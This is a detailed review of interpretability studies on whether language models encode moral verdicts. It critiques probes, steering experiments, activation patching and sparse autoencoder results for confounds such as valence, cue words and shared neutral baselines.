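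Cho and colleagues first ruled out two other explanations. One was that models rate unusual sentences lower, since wrongdoing and bad grammar are both rare in text. But Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammatical ratings still correlated at 0.49 after the team controlled for how improbable each sentence was to the model. The other was that the grammatical errors had garbled the moral content. But when models corrected the sentences, they kept the actors and actions in at least 91% of cases, and any loss of meaning was about equal for good and bad deeds.

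Valence is harder to rule out. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences for both valence and morality, and the two ratings correlated at 1.00. The usual way to control for a third variable is a partial correlation. For morality $M$, grammar $G$ and valence $V$, it is

$$r_{MG\cdot V} = \frac{r_{MG} - r_{MV}\, r_{GV}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{MV}^2)(1 - r_{GV}^2)}}$$

The denominator is zero when $r_{MV} = 1$, so no statistical adjustment can separate morality from valence in the original sentences, and the researchers had to write new ones.

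Cho and colleagues first wrote two sets with no moral content, using 17 scenes ranging from the first warm day after winter to a dead rat behind the cupboard. In the 11 models with a clear grammar effect, valence and grammar ratings correlated at less than 0.2 on average, compared with 0.37 for morality and grammar. Only one of the 11 correlations was significant. They conclude that moral content, not valence, drives the grammar effect. This is probably too strong, because all 11 correlations were positive. The comparison is also somewhat biased against finding a valence effect, since a dead rat is much less upsetting than a moral example such as a massacre.

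Valence matters more for price. It correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of 19 models. The correlation was 0.85 in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.73 for morality, and 0.49 in GPT-5.4 Nano, compared with 0.46. These models rate the object as worth more when the scene is pleasant, even if nobody in it does anything good.

The second pair of new sets comes closer to separating morality from valence. In one scene, a stallholder sells almost nothing all morning, then runs after an old man to return the twenty he overpaid. In the matching scene, the stallholder sells out by noon and keeps the old man's twenty. Claude gave both scenes the same valence (5.0) but very different moral ratings (7.0 and 2.8). Across the full sets, the correlation between morality and valence fell to 0.57 for the grammar sentences and 0.67 for the price sentences. These correlations are still high, but low enough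 to adjust for.

On these sentences, Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammatical ratings correlated at 0.38, or 0.30 after adjusting for valence. Its moral and price ratings correlated at 0.45 before the adjustment and 0.46 after. Moral content therefore seems to have an effect separate from valence in this model. However, the adjustment relies on Claude's valence ratings, and any error in them would leave some of valence's influence in the result. The paper also reports this test in detail for only one model, which is now old.

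These valence checks all concern the models' ratings. The moral direction still comes from the original 96 sentences, where heroism is uplifting and mass murder is horrifying. The controls used to validate it, animal size and wet weather, have little to do with pleasantness, so a direction made partly of valence would pass them too. Reversing such a direction could also have improved the price ratings by cancelling the effect of pleasantness. Building the direction from pairs like the two stallholders would help settle this, as would reversing a plain sentiment direction to see whether the grammar and price ratings improve just as much.

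## Do directions built from moral and neutral sentences carry a verdict?

Cho and colleagues contrasted good deeds with bad ones, so their moral direction could at least contain a verdict. Many other studies contrast moral sentences with neutral ones, which can reveal moral relevance but can't single out the verdict.

How much of the verdict gets into such a direction depends on the mix of moral sentences. Let $x$ stand for moral relevance and $y$ for the verdict, as in the sums and differences from sentiment research. Neutral texts then average zero, good deeds $x + y$, and bad deeds $x - y$. If a share $g$ of the moral sentences describes good deeds, subtracting the neutral average gives

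$$d = g(x+y) + (1-g)(x-y) = x + (2g-1)\,y$$

If the moral sentences describe equal numbers of good and bad deeds, the verdict cancels and the direction carries only moral relevance. If they describe only bad deeds, the direction is $x - y$, and a theft could score high because it is a moral matter, because it is wrong, or for both reasons.

Some recent studies use other contrasts. Yu and colleagues compare moral violations with breaches of convention. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares virtuous and vicious endings of the same sentence. Xu and colleagues use ethical questions that have correct answers. Each contrast rules out only some of the alternative interpretations.

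### Moral foundations theory

Most of these studies take their categories from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others. It holds that people's moral judgments draw on several innate concerns, called foundations. Care is about suffering and kindness, fairness about justice and cheating, and loyalty about standing by one's group or betraying it. Authority is about respecting or defying legitimate leaders and traditions, and sanctity is about purity and disgust. Liberty, which is about oppression, was added later. The theory also predicts that the foundations form two clusters, with care, fairness and liberty protecting individuals and the other three binding groups together. The two clusters don't appear in every culture, however. Critics such as Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray also think that moral judgments are mostly based on perceived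 harm.

The name of a moral foundation identifies a text's topic but not its verdict. "Loyalty" covers both the soldier who stands by his comrades and the one who betrays them. Some foundations also overlap with the rival readings. Authority includes disrespect, which is close to rudeness, and much of what falls under sanctity is simply disgusting.

### What six moral directions have in common

Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained the six foundation probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* on small open models from Ai2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from handwritten examples. Each moral sentence is paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Each foundation has 40 pairs, 32 for training and 8 for testing.

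Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of the main model, OLMo-2 1B. But accuracy was already between 94% and 100% in the first layer, where hidden states mostly reflect individual words, so vocabulary alone may have been enough to tell the paired sentences apart.

Reblitz-Richardson was more interested in how the six directions relate to one another. If the model only registered moral content in general, all six would be nearly the same, with cosines close to 1. If the foundations had nothing in common, the cosines would be close to 0. At layer 7 the average was 0.26, and every pair of directions had a positive cosine. A simple way to picture this is

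$$\hat w_i = \sqrt{c}\;\hat m + \sqrt{1-c}\;\hat r_i$$

where $\hat m$ is a component that all six directions share and each $\hat r_i$ is specific to one foundation. If the specific parts are at right angles to $\hat m$ and to one another, any two directions have a cosine of $c$. A value of 0.26 means that the shared component accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the method itself creates such a component by building directions for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (such as formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

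| Directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Six moral foundations, each sentence with its own neutral twin | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts, each sentence with its own neutral twin | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts, all with the same 40 neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The non-moral probes also reached 100% accuracy, so their near-zero average isn't due to probes that failed to learn.

The last row shows how easily a study can produce a shared component by accident. Suppose that the average hidden states $a_i$ and $a_j$ for two concepts, and the average $n$ for the neutral sentences, all have length one and are at right angles to one another. Subtracting the same $n$ from both gives

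$$\cos(a_i - n,\; a_j - n) = \frac{n \cdot n}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The two concepts have nothing in common, but both differences contain $-n$, which makes their cosine positive. The cosine would be zero if each concept had its own neutral average, at right angles to the other. The calculation with a shared neutral average is for differences of means, but its result is very close to the 0.53 that the probes gave. The moral probes used separate twins, so a shared neutral pool can't explain their 0.26.

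However, a shared neutral average could explain much of a later result in the same paper. In a replication, Reblitz-Richardson took 30 published moral vignettes, five per foundation, and subtracted the same neutral average from each group. The average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson attributes these high values to the small sample, but a shared neutral average alone would produce a cosine of about 0.5. The replication therefore adds little evidence that the foundations share a component.

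The average cosine also depends on the method. In the first layer, it was 0.22 for the probes and 0.41 for plain differences of means, so the difference of means evidently keeps more of whatever the foundations share.

### The missing emotional control

The contrast between 0.26 and 0.013 rules out an artifact of the method but not a shared topic. There is little reason to expect the directions for tense, register and grammaticality to line up, because they have no common subject, as the six foundations do. Directions built from six kinds of sentence about cooking, each paired with a neutral sentence, might also share a component, and it would have nothing to do with right and wrong.

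Emotion is an even more plausible explanation, because sentences about cruelty, betrayal and degradation are all emotionally charged. The non-moral battery includes only one sentiment direction, which can't show whether several kinds of charged text share a component. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and names the control that would help: pleasant and unpleasant sentences without moral content, each paired with a neutral counterpart. For instance, "The avalanche buried the cabin" could be paired with "The snow covered the cabin".

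Some models' price ratings rose with pleasantness even in the scenes without moral content that Cho and colleagues wrote, which is a reason to expect emotion to matter. If directions built from emotionally charged but non-moral sentences also contained $\hat m$, the shared component would be emotional charge, not a verdict. If they didn't, moral relevance would be the better explanation, and that isn't a verdict either.

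Reblitz-Richardson draws a bolder conclusion from a second experiment, which used 300 dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The dilemma directions come from probes trained to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral sentences. On average, 11.8% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundation directions, compared with 4.4% for unrelated foundations. The two foundations contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents the conflict rather than a judgment it has already reached.

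That conclusion doesn't follow, because the probes learned only whether a text was a dilemma. All the dilemmas for a pair of foundations had the same label, whichever side had the better case. A direction trained on those labels would draw on both foundations even if the model had firmly decided that the nurse was right. Finding a judgment would require labels that separate dilemmas in which care should take priority from those in which authority should.

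Reblitz-Richardson also ablated the foundation directions in a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about the others. But Reblitz-Richardson did not compare this with removing random directions, and treats the result as preliminary.

### Moral violations and broken conventions

Yu and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, a distinction psychologists have drawn since Elliot Turiel. They used GPT-5-mini to expand a published set of vignettes to about 200 per category. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. A vignette about convention might describe someone wearing pajamas to a business lunch (a made-up example).

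This contrast excludes a direction that responds to any broken norm, because such a direction would score both sides alike. The control is valuable because Liga and colleagues found that the model components with the largest effects on moral prompts usually affect control prompts too. The contrast also rules out sentence format as an explanation, since the format is the same throughout.

Comparing moral violations with breaches of convention still can't isolate a verdict, because none of the vignettes describes a good deed. Moral violations are also usually more serious and more upsetting. A direction between the two could therefore measure how wrong an act is, how unpleasant it is, or what kind of wrong it is.

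Yu and colleagues checked for differences in tone by scoring all the vignettes with VADER, a program that estimates sentiment mainly from a list of rated words. The averages ranged from −0.19 for authority to 0.21 for loyalty, with social norms at 0.01. They conclude that the directions are unlikely to reflect a single negative valence. This is reasonable as far as the wording goes, but the loyalty vignettes describe disloyal acts and still have the most positive score, so VADER evidently doesn't capture much of what makes an event unpleasant.

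The spread of the scores raises another doubt, because the standard deviation was 0.13 for social norms and 0.21 to 0.31 for the foundations. The moral vignettes probably contain more emotionally charged words, both positive and negative, which largely cancel in the averages. If so, a direction that measured emotional charge of either kind would separate the vignettes from the social norms.

The sparse autoencoder features closest to these directions often respond to a topic more than to a moral judgment. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the care features activates most strongly on graphic descriptions of suffering, including an account of rabbits being eaten alive by maggots, which is horrible but involves no wrongdoing. The authority features include one for management procedures and one for job titles such as "assistant professor". A feature listed under fairness responds to discussions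 of how strong the evidence from studies is. Other features fit morality better, such as one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for condemnations of bullying and coercion.

The team also tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the best base model, at the layers with the clearest separation, a post about a given foundation scored higher than a comparison post about 66% of the time, averaged over the five foundations (chance is 50%). In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers in the base version and at 4% after instruction tuning. Even the best of these results is weak for monitoring individual texts.

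### What steering along a foundation changes

Adding a foundation's direction raised a model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs. The questionnaire measures how strongly someone endorses concerns such as loyalty or purity. A higher score means the model gives a concern more weight, which isn't the same as judging particular acts differently. Yu and colleagues similarly write that steering along the care direction changes "how Care-coded a model's responses are".

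The count of 68 is also partly due to how the team chose the layers. For each combination, they chose the layer with the largest positive effect among those where the score changed roughly in proportion to steering strength. A small push along almost any direction changes a model's output roughly in proportion to its size, and with dozens of layers to choose from, at least one is likely to show a positive effect. Testing random directions with the same selection rule would show how unusual 68 out of 70 is.

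In a more convincing experiment, the team steered along the difference between care and authority and gave the models a different questionnaire, about general values. Psychological theory predicts that three of the measured scores, such as concern for others' welfare, should rise and three, such as attachment to tradition, should fall. The scores moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases. A tendency to agree with everything couldn't produce this pattern, so the direction seems to affect which concerns a model emphasizes. The experiment doesn't show what verdict the model would give on a particular theft.

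### Virtue and vice in two languages

Hu and colleagues come closer to capturing a verdict, because they subtract activations on vice sentences from activations on virtue sentences. Gemini 3 Pro wrote their 15,222 English and Chinese sentences in pairs with the same opening. In one pair, a homeless man asks for change, and the narrator either shows "genuine compassion" and gives money or shows "total indifference" and gives only a look. Both endings are about the same moral matter and have similar length and structure, so neither moral relevance nor grammar can explain the difference between them.

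A direction could separate the endings by vocabulary alone. The sentences have to use words from a dictionary of moral terms, such as "compassion", "cruel" and "traitor", so most of them name the virtue or vice as well as describing the act. Most of the virtuous endings are also more pleasant.

The dictionary's categories also don't always match a verdict. One sentence counts as a vice because the narrator launches a protest against a leader's new policy, and another because someone spreads "dangerous heresies". Whether either act is wrong depends on the policy or the doctrine, so a direction that tracked verdicts correctly would fail to match some of these labels.

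To check whether the probes relied on surface features, the team trained probes for each virtue and vice in either English or Chinese and tested them in the other language. For care, probes trained on Chinese were about 28 percentage points more accurate on English than English-trained probes were on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, the English-trained probes transferred better, by about 30 points. The vice side of sanctity transferred well in both directions, while three of the ten categories transferred poorly in both.

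Hu and colleagues attribute the asymmetries to culture. They suggest, for example, that the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, is broader than the English idea of care. But the two dictionaries also sort words differently. The Chinese one lists incorruptibility under loyalty, while an English speaker would expect to find it under fairness. Some of the asymmetries may therefore come from the dictionaries rather than from how the model represents morality.

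Successful transfer shows that a probe doesn't depend on English spelling or grammar. The probe could still be tracking vocabulary or valence, because a word and its translation share most of their meaning and tone. The team itself explains some of the transfer by emotional tone, suggesting that the vice side of sanctity transfers well because degradation triggers disgust in both cultures, and that Chinese terms for betrayal, such as "national pest", carry "clear, transferable negative sentiment".

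The team then steered Llama 3.1 along the virtue-minus-vice directions while it completed neutral openings. The table shows the share of completions that GPT-5 classified as virtuous.

| Foundation | Steered towards vice | No steering | Steered towards virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
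| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |

These effects are mostly large, but the sample completions suggest that some of them are changes in mood. After an opening about visiting a historic temple, steering towards vice produced "I was disgusted by its stench", and steering towards virtue produced praise for its "serene atmosphere", but neither completion describes anyone behaving well or badly. Other examples involve conduct, such as one where the narrator either helps an elderly woman with her dropped groceries or is too busy. Steering the same openings along a plain sentiment direction would show how much of the effect in the table is due to pleasantness.

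Hu and colleagues also fed each direction back into the model and asked it for the "most relevant moral keyword or ethical principle". The directions for fairness and authority both produced "justice". But because they had asked for a moral term, a moral answer is weak evidence that the direction is moral.

The directions are useful whether or not they carry a verdict. When the team added them only to prompts in which a probe had detected a vice, the model complied with 19.7% of harmful requests on a standard test and wrongly refused 2% of harmless ones. Both rates were lower than without steering. A safety method can work well even if no one knows whether it acts through a verdict, tone, or a more general effect on refusals.

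### Five ethical frameworks, five questions

If a model had one direction for right and wrong, a probe trained on one kind of ethical question should also work on others. Xu and colleagues tested this with the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on deontology (duties and rules) was 67% accurate on virtue, and one trained on commonsense morality was 51% accurate on justice, which is close to chance. They conclude that the model doesn't reduce ethics to a single scale of good and bad.

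The five parts ask different questions, however, and the correct answer is often not a verdict on the act.

| Part | Question in the prompt | What the correct answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | Whether the act is acceptable |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? | Whether the treatment is fair |
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur? | Whether a rule or excuse applies |
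| Virtue | Does this behavior reflect this trait? | Whether the trait fits the behavior |
| Utilitarianism | Which is preferable? | Which scenario is more pleasant |

In the virtue part, a man who cheats at cards fits the trait "dishonest", so the correct answer is yes even though the act is wrong. A pure verdict direction would do badly on such items. The 67% transfer from deontology may instead reflect something both tasks share, such as checking whether one part of the prompt fits the other. The utilitarian labels come from pairs of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, which makes valence hard to avoid.

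Both answers occur with the same question, so the cue word can't explain a probe's accuracy within one part. In the utilitarian part, randomizing the order of the two scenarios also prevents a probe from succeeding by position. But each part has its own question and style, so a probe can rely on wording patterns that are absent from the other parts. The weak agreement between predictions for original and reworded scenarios suggests that this happened. If a probe fails to transfer between parts, that therefore doesn't prove that the model has no common verdict direction.

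The threshold is another possible cause. A probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and the threshold may not suit a new kind of text even if the direction does. Reblitz-Richardson found that some of the foundation probes performed close to chance when they classified narrative dilemmas with their old thresholds, yet their directions ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs. Ranking just and unjust versions of a scenario along the commonsense direction would show whether the threshold also explains the 51%.

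Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that the probes matter to behavior. They computed a conflict score from the predictions of the deontology and utilitarianism probes, $p_d$ and $p_u$, and their confidence, $c_d$ and $c_u$:

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u)$$

The score is high only when the probes disagree and both are confident. In three models, it correlated at 0.29 to 0.36 with how much the model's answer varied over ten attempts. This correlation would make sense if two moral standards were competing inside the model. But the team acknowledges that a long or ambiguous scenario could cause both the disagreement between probes and the variation in answers, and they haven't yet controlled for difficulty.

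## Do models judge a theft with the same components as a rude remark?

The studies described so far looked for directions, mostly by comparing moral texts with neutral ones or with other moral texts. Liga and colleagues looked for the components that produce a model's answers to moral questions, and checked whether the same components produce its answers about manners, prudence, taste or evidence. They used seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned version of each, for a total of 14.

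As explained earlier, a component that reacts to "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may be responding to moral content, to any norm of conduct, or only to the cue word. Other prompts can tell these possibilities apart:

| If the component responds to | Theft, "is morally" | Rude remark, "is morally" | Theft, "is" | Bad harvest, "is morally" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | strong | weak | strong | weak |
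| Any norm of conduct | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| The word "morally" | strong | strong | weak | strong |

### The pairs and the endings

Each test item is a pair of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other.

| Standard | Shared part of the phrase | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking | 80 |
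| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting | 37 |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding | 22 |
| Taste | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking | 24 |
| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought | 40 |

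The 107 pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence are the *norm pairs*. Like the moral pairs, they involve judging what someone does, but by a nonmoral standard. In the descriptive pairs, one thing is better than another, but no one's conduct is being judged.

Anthropic's Claude drafted the pairs, and five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 of them. A pair was kept only if at least four of the five chose the intended version as better and identified the intended kind of standard, which left 227 pairs. The raters also scored how far the difference in each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the norm pairs 0.2, so the etiquette pairs are a real non-moral control. The prudence pairs are less cleanly separated, because the raters often saw choices such as picking something on poor grounds as a matter of evidence too.

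Every phrase appeared with the ending "is morally" and with the ending "is". Two warm-up sentences came first, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad, because without them the models rarely continued a bare "is" with an evaluative word. The team then read the model's answer from the probabilities of the next word:

$$S = P(\text{14 positive words}) - P(\text{14 negative words})$$

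The positive words include "acceptable", "right" and "good", and the negative ones include "wrong" and "bad". The *gap* of a pair is $S$ for the better version minus $S$ for the worse one, so a large gap means the model's output clearly favors comforting the child over mocking it.

### Activation patching and shares

Each layer of a model contains several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Activation patching* measures how much one head contributes to the difference between two answers:

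1. Run the model on the better version and save the output of every head at every token.
2. Run it on the worse version and note the score $S$.
3. Run the worse version again, but replace one head's output with the saved output from the better version.
4. Record how far the score moves. This is the head's effect on that pair.

Steps 3 and 4 are then repeated for each of the remaining heads in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 in total. The two versions of a pair have the same number of tokens, so each saved output can be inserted at the matching token position.

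A larger effect on moral pairs than on control pairs doesn't show that a head is specialized for morality. An earlier search using this test, with 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones, picked out 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B, but most of the model can't be specialized for morality. Nearly all heads had larger effects on the moral pairs, by a factor of 2.25 on average. When the team used norm pairs with the same "is morally" ending as controls, the factor fell to 1.03. The original controls had different endings, different answer words and no judged conduct, and any of these could have produced the difference.

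The team therefore converted effects into *shares*. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, its share is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

In an invented example, three heads have effects of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 on a moral pair and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 on an etiquette pair. The first head's effect is three times as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total is one half on both pairs. Its effect is smaller on the etiquette pair because the answer differs less there.

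The measure ignores the sign of an effect, so a head could have equal shares on moral and etiquette questions even if it pushed the model toward the right answer on the first and the wrong answer on the second. Showing that the head plays the same role in both therefore requires other evidence besides equal shares.

### The same attention heads

For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that had looked most specific to morality in the earlier search. They divided the heads' average share on the new moral pairs by the heads' average share on the norm pairs. A ratio of 1 means the heads contribute equally to both.

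Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Before running the models on these pairs, the team decided to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference. Against etiquette alone, the ratio was 0.95 with the word and 0.94 without it. So these heads account for about as much of a model's judgment when it judges someone who avoids the host as when it judges someone who mocks a child.

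The heads don't depend on the cue word either. Without "morally", they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. When used without the warm-up sentences, "morally" produced a small lean towards moral pairs (1.12), but "socially" produced most of the same lean (1.08).

To check whether a better search would find heads that respond to morality, the team chose ten heads on a random half of the new moral pairs and measured them on the other half. Heads chosen this way will favor moral pairs a little even if they don't respond to morality, because any two sets of pairs spread their effects across heads slightly differently. The team therefore repeated the procedure with the norm pairs, choosing heads on half of them and measuring how much those heads favored the other half.

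| Heads chosen on | Advantage for their own kind, with "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Norm pairs | 1.01 | 1.12 |

The first row does not clearly exceed the second, as it should if there were special moral heads. Without the cue word, the heads chosen on norm pairs are more selective. With "morally" but no warm-up sentences, the advantage reversed (1.18 against 0.93), so the small differences seem to depend on the prompt.

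Two other measurements are consistent with the equal shares. At the last token, the ten heads put 28% of their attention on "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head, and distributed their attention almost identically on moral and norm pairs. The difference between the two versions of a pair also reached the last token at about the same layer for both kinds of pair. Half of that difference had arrived by 53% of the way through the model without the cue word, and by 67% with it.

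### Removing the heads

Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but the model may not need that head to produce it. To test whether the ten heads are needed, Liga and colleagues replaced their outputs with the average over all prompts, which removes any information the heads carry about the particular phrase. The table gives the median reduction in the gap, measured on a log-odds version of the score so that different prompts are comparable. The last column counts the models in which replacing these ten heads reduced the gap for moral pairs more than replacing any of 20 random sets of ten.

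| Prompt | Moral | Norm | Descriptive | Random heads, moral pairs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, "is morally" | 28% | 34% | 28% | 2% | 11 of 14 |
| Warm-up, "is" | 26% | 30% | 23% | 2% | 9 of 14 |
| "is socially" | 37% | 35% | 22% | 4% | 14 of 14 |
| "is" and nothing else | 24% | 22% | 14% | 3% | 13 of 14 |
| "Is the following good or bad?" | 30% | 35% | 30% | 3% | 11 of 14 |
| Choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% | 13% | 5% | 6 of 14 |

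Moral and norm pairs lose similar amounts in every row. This resolves the concern about signs, because a head that helped moral answers but hurt etiquette answers would not produce losses on both.

The result is weaker for the prompt in the last row, where the model chooses between the two versions by naming a letter and so never has to produce a word such as "good" or "wrong". With that prompt, the ten heads clearly mattered in fewer than half of the models, and removing them widened the gap in two. Part of these heads' role may therefore be to turn an evaluation into an evaluative word. A model that acts on a moral judgment without stating it might rely on other components.

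The phrases are also short and artificial, so the team tried 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. Half were acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half were not ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads reduced the average difference in score between the two groups by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

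That is a large loss of contrast between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, but their ranking suffered much less. The chance that the model scores a random acceptable scenario higher than a random unacceptable one fell from 90% to 86% in one prompt and from 93% to 87% in another. Much of the information about which acts are acceptable evidently reaches the answer by other routes. The result shows that the heads matter for ordinary sentences, but it doesn't show whether they are specific to morality, because every scenario in this test is a moral one.

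### Features that follow the word "morally"

The sparse autoencoder results are very different, and they suggest that labeling features by comparing moral and neutral prompts can mislead. Liga and colleagues used 14 sparse autoencoders covering seven of the models. In each one, between 37 and 222 features separated the earlier moral prompts from the neutral ones. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically", so the features may reflect this difference in wording.

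Swapping the prompts' endings in Llama-3.2-1B showed that the features mostly tracked the ending. A group of 91 features had an average strength of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. The strength rose to 0.096 when the neutral prompts ended in "morally" and fell to 0.007 when the moral prompts ended in "typically".

The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 autoencoders. When descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest, ended in "morally", they activated these features 70% to 99% as much as moral phrases did. Without the word, the features' activation on moral phrases dropped to between 1% and 33% of its previous level.

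The team also tried other cue words. The second column below shows how active the features were on moral pairs compared with when the cue was "is morally", as a median across ten autoencoders that read from layer 7 or deeper. The third column shows how many features a separate search found that distinguish moral pairs from norm pairs. To see whether that count was high, the team compared it with the number of features that distinguish some kinds of norm from others, such as prudence and etiquette from taste and evidence.

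| Ending | Activation of the original features | Autoencoders where moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 100% | 12 of 14 |
| "is ethically" | 79% | 7 of 14 |
| "is socially" | 50% | 2 of 14 |
| "is logically" | 31% | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | 18% | 9 of 14 |
| "is" | 16% | 3 of 14 |

The original features respond to the word at the position where the researchers read them, and they barely activate when "morally" moves to the start of the sentence. The distinction between moral and norm pairs, however, appears with a moral cue at either end of the sentence. The cue may bring out something specific to morality, or "morally" may simply suit moral phrases best. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because "socially" made the etiquette pairs stand apart in five autoencoders, and no other ending in this comparison did so in any.

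The autoencoders are poor instruments for this question, however. Let $d$ be the difference between the model's hidden states on the two versions of a pair, and $\hat d$ the same difference as the autoencoder reconstructs it. The team measured how much of the difference survives with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert d - \hat d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that showed no difference between the versions would score 0. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 scored below 0. The features describe a prompt fairly well but miss most of what changes when comforting becomes mocking, which is where a verdict would be. We can conclude little about the model from failing to find a verdict feature here.

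Cue words can get into a difference of means in the same way if only the moral texts contain them.

### One direction for every judgment

Liga and colleagues also built directions by subtracting the mean last-token activation for the worse versions of the pairs from the mean for the better versions. Adding such a direction three quarters of the way through the model raised the evaluation of moral, norm and descriptive phrases in all 14 models, with or without the word "morally". One step typically moved the score by 70% to 150% of the gap between a pair's two versions.

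The paper is inconsistent about which pairs went into this direction. The main text mentions only norm pairs, but according to the appendix, the team combined moral and norm pairs. If moral pairs helped to build the direction, its effect on moral answers is less surprising. But the team also built separate directions from moral pairs alone and norm pairs alone, and the cosine between these was 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. Adding one unit of the norm direction, towards good manners and sound evidence, therefore also moves a text 0.72 to 0.94 units along the moral direction, towards moral approval.

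The direction from the descriptive pairs pointed nearly the same way, with cosines of 0.62 to 0.88. A good harvest doesn't satisfy any norm of conduct, so all three directions seem to share a general good-bad axis. Single neurons show a similar pattern. In the later layers, the average changes in their activity from the better to the worse version of each pair correlated at 0.70 to 0.94 between moral and norm pairs, and at 0.45 to 0.88 between moral and descriptive pairs.

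The shared axis may reflect the model's answer more than the act. At that depth, the last token's hidden state is close to producing the next word, which comes from the same list of evaluative words for every kind of pair. Any two directions that separate "about to say *good*" from "about to say *bad*" should therefore be similar. The team's results support this reading. In most of the eight smallest models, reversing a direction for the answer words at this depth reversed most or all of the gap for every kind of pair. A direction taken from the end of the phrase, before the model has to answer, might be less general.

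The cosines are also consistent with a separate moral component. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of the moral direction's squared length lies outside the norm direction ($1 - 0.94^2$), and at 0.72, 48% does. Some of this remainder must come from noise and subject matter, since the moral pairs mention children and theft more often than tents and statistics.

### Judged conduct or good fortune?

The ten heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on norm pairs than on descriptive pairs. But the descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests and strawberries, while the norm pairs were all about what people do, so the heads may be responding to human actions rather than to norms of conduct.

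The team therefore wrote descriptive pairs about people, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". In each phrase, something good or bad happens to someone, but nobody behaves well or badly. Three language models checked the pairs in place of the human raters and kept 58 of 66. The models had agreed closely with the raters on the earlier pairs, though they were more lenient.

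When the prompt left out "morally", the heads had the same share on the raffle pairs as on norm pairs (a ratio of 1.00), and 1.22 times their share on pairs about things. The presence of a person therefore accounted for the whole extra fifth. When the prompt included "morally", the share on raffle pairs was about halfway between the shares on the other two kinds, so a judgment of conduct may add something when the prompt asks for one.

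A raffle win is pleasant but morally neutral. Components that respond to it as they do to a kept promise are evaluating in a very broad sense, which these experiments can't distinguish from tracking valence. The study's norm pairs rule out that the heads are specific to morality, but don't show that they are specific to norms.

### What is specific to morality

The models represent which standard a situation involves, even though the ten heads treat all standards alike. The team gave each model five example sentences, then had it complete phrases such as "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of". Among words for the five standards, the most probable one matched the human raters' standard in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, it matched in 54% to 76% of cases.

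In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the team also looked for this information in prompts that asked only for "good" or "bad". They used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the model's next output from the hidden state at any layer, treating the remaining layers as a linear function. Even when the prompt mentioned no standard, the estimated probability of words like "morality" was higher for a moral phrase than for a norm phrase at least 95% of the time at the best layer.

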